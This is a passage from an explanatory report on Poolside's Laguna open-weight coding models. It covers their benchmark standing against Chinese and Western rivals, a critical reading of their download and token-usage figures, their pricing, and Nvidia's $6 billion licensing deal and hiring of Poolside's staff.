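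| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 2,800 / 50 | 88.3 | – | 69.0 |
| Hy3 | Tencent, China | 295 / 21 | 71.7 | 57.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | DeepSeek, China | 1,600 / 49 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 9.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | Zhipu AI, China | 753 / 40 | – | – | 44.0 |

S 2.1 had the highest Terminal-Bench score of the Western open models in the comparison. If the revised benchmark has about as many tasks as the old one, S 2.1's lead over Inkling and its gaps to Hy3 and DeepSeek are small enough to be chance. Its lead over the two Western models of similar size is far too large to be chance. The comparison predates two other Western open-weight models of 2026, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo.

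According to The Next Web, Poolside also said that no Western company had released an open model of this size for 11 months. But Nemotron 3 Super and Mistral Small 4 are almost exactly the same size and came out within that period, so the claim is true only if it is limited to models that could compete on these tests.

Kimi K3 is well ahead of S 2.1 and about level with the best closed models in Poolside's ranking, so the strongest open model in July was still Chinese. But at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 GB, which is too much for a customer who needs to run a model on one desktop machine. S 2.1's weights take up about 60 GB at the same precision and fit on a single DGX Spark. The Next Web puts S 2.1 at 10 to 15 points behind the closed leaders on Terminal-Bench, but it is 18.6 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 88.8%.

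### How much do people use the models?

Four weeks after the launch, Randery reported more than 50,000 downloads of XS.2. By 22 June, Hugging Face showed 232,000 for XS.2 and 2,710 for M.1. M.1's low figure is not surprising, since its vLLM recipe calls for a server with eight H200 chips to run it uncompressed.

The figure for XS.2 is harder to interpret. Nearly all of those downloads were of the original 67 GB version, which most personal computers can't run. Poolside's three compressed versions together had about 11,500. Many of the downloads may therefore have come from servers or automated jobs that fetch a new copy each time they start. The count doesn't separate automated downloads from those made by people, or show whether anyone used the model afterward. It can also miss real use, because it excludes copies from Ollama and conversions by other developers, and because a government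 agency could download XS.2 once and share it with a thousand programmers on an isolated network.

According to *Pulse*, Poolside's page of usage statistics, its hosted models had processed 26.5 trillion tokens since the first launch, up from the 1 trillion that Randery reported in May. This is better evidence that people run the models, but it exaggerates the amount of work, because a harness resends the whole session at every step. In the earlier example of a session that grows by 1,500 tokens per step, the session is about 130,000 tokens long after 87 steps, but the model has processed about 5.7 million. At that rate, 26.5 trillion tokens would equal about 4.6 million sessions. The total also includes benchmark runs.

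Much of this use was free, so it is weak evidence of what customers would pay. XS 2.1 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens on Poolside's paid service. Even if Poolside had charged the output price for all 26.5 trillion tokens, it would have earned only about $5.3 million.

Developers can use Laguna S 2.1 in coding agents such as Cline, Kilo and OpenCode, and NVIDIA has offered Laguna XS 2.1 on its own model service since 15 July. Poolside also has a macOS app, which can run other open models and the Claude and Codex agents as well, according to Air Street Press' *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1*. The models are therefore easy to try, but that isn't evidence that many people choose them.

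### Nvidia's $6 billion deal

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Poolside's Model Factory, far more than Poolside could have earned from its API. The models were already free, but publishing them had not given away the Model Factory, the part of the business that Nvidia wanted most.

As Dina reports, Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in Poolside, at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. The three founders are staying, and Poolside insisted in a letter to investors that the deal was "not an acquisition". But Nvidia offered jobs to 109 people. Kant had counted about that many researchers and engineers in total in July, so the offers probably went to nearly all of the technical staff.

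Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027. That leaves it with the $1 billion investment for new models, half of what it had tried to raise for the lost cluster.

Kwon (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* that about 100 engineers will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open-weight models. Nvidia profits from open models even when it gives them away, because people need chips to run them. Yang reports in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* that some lawmakers object that such licensing deals avoid merger review. Nvidia had earlier used the same structure in a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq.

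Nvidia then moved to buy Hugging Face, the site that distributes Laguna's weights, for $12.9 billion, Forlini (2026) reported in September. The payments company Stripe now owns OpenRouter, the other main way for the public to access the models, according to Fortune (2026).

The future of the Laguna family is uncertain. Poolside began pre-training a larger model in mid-July, about five weeks before news of the deal, but does not appear to have released it. OpenRouter's *Laguna S 2.1 (free)* still describes S 2.1 as the company's latest coding model. Open Source For You reports that the founders will pursue separate research and are free to license the Model Factory to others. The next public model to use Laguna's methods may therefore be a Nemotron model.
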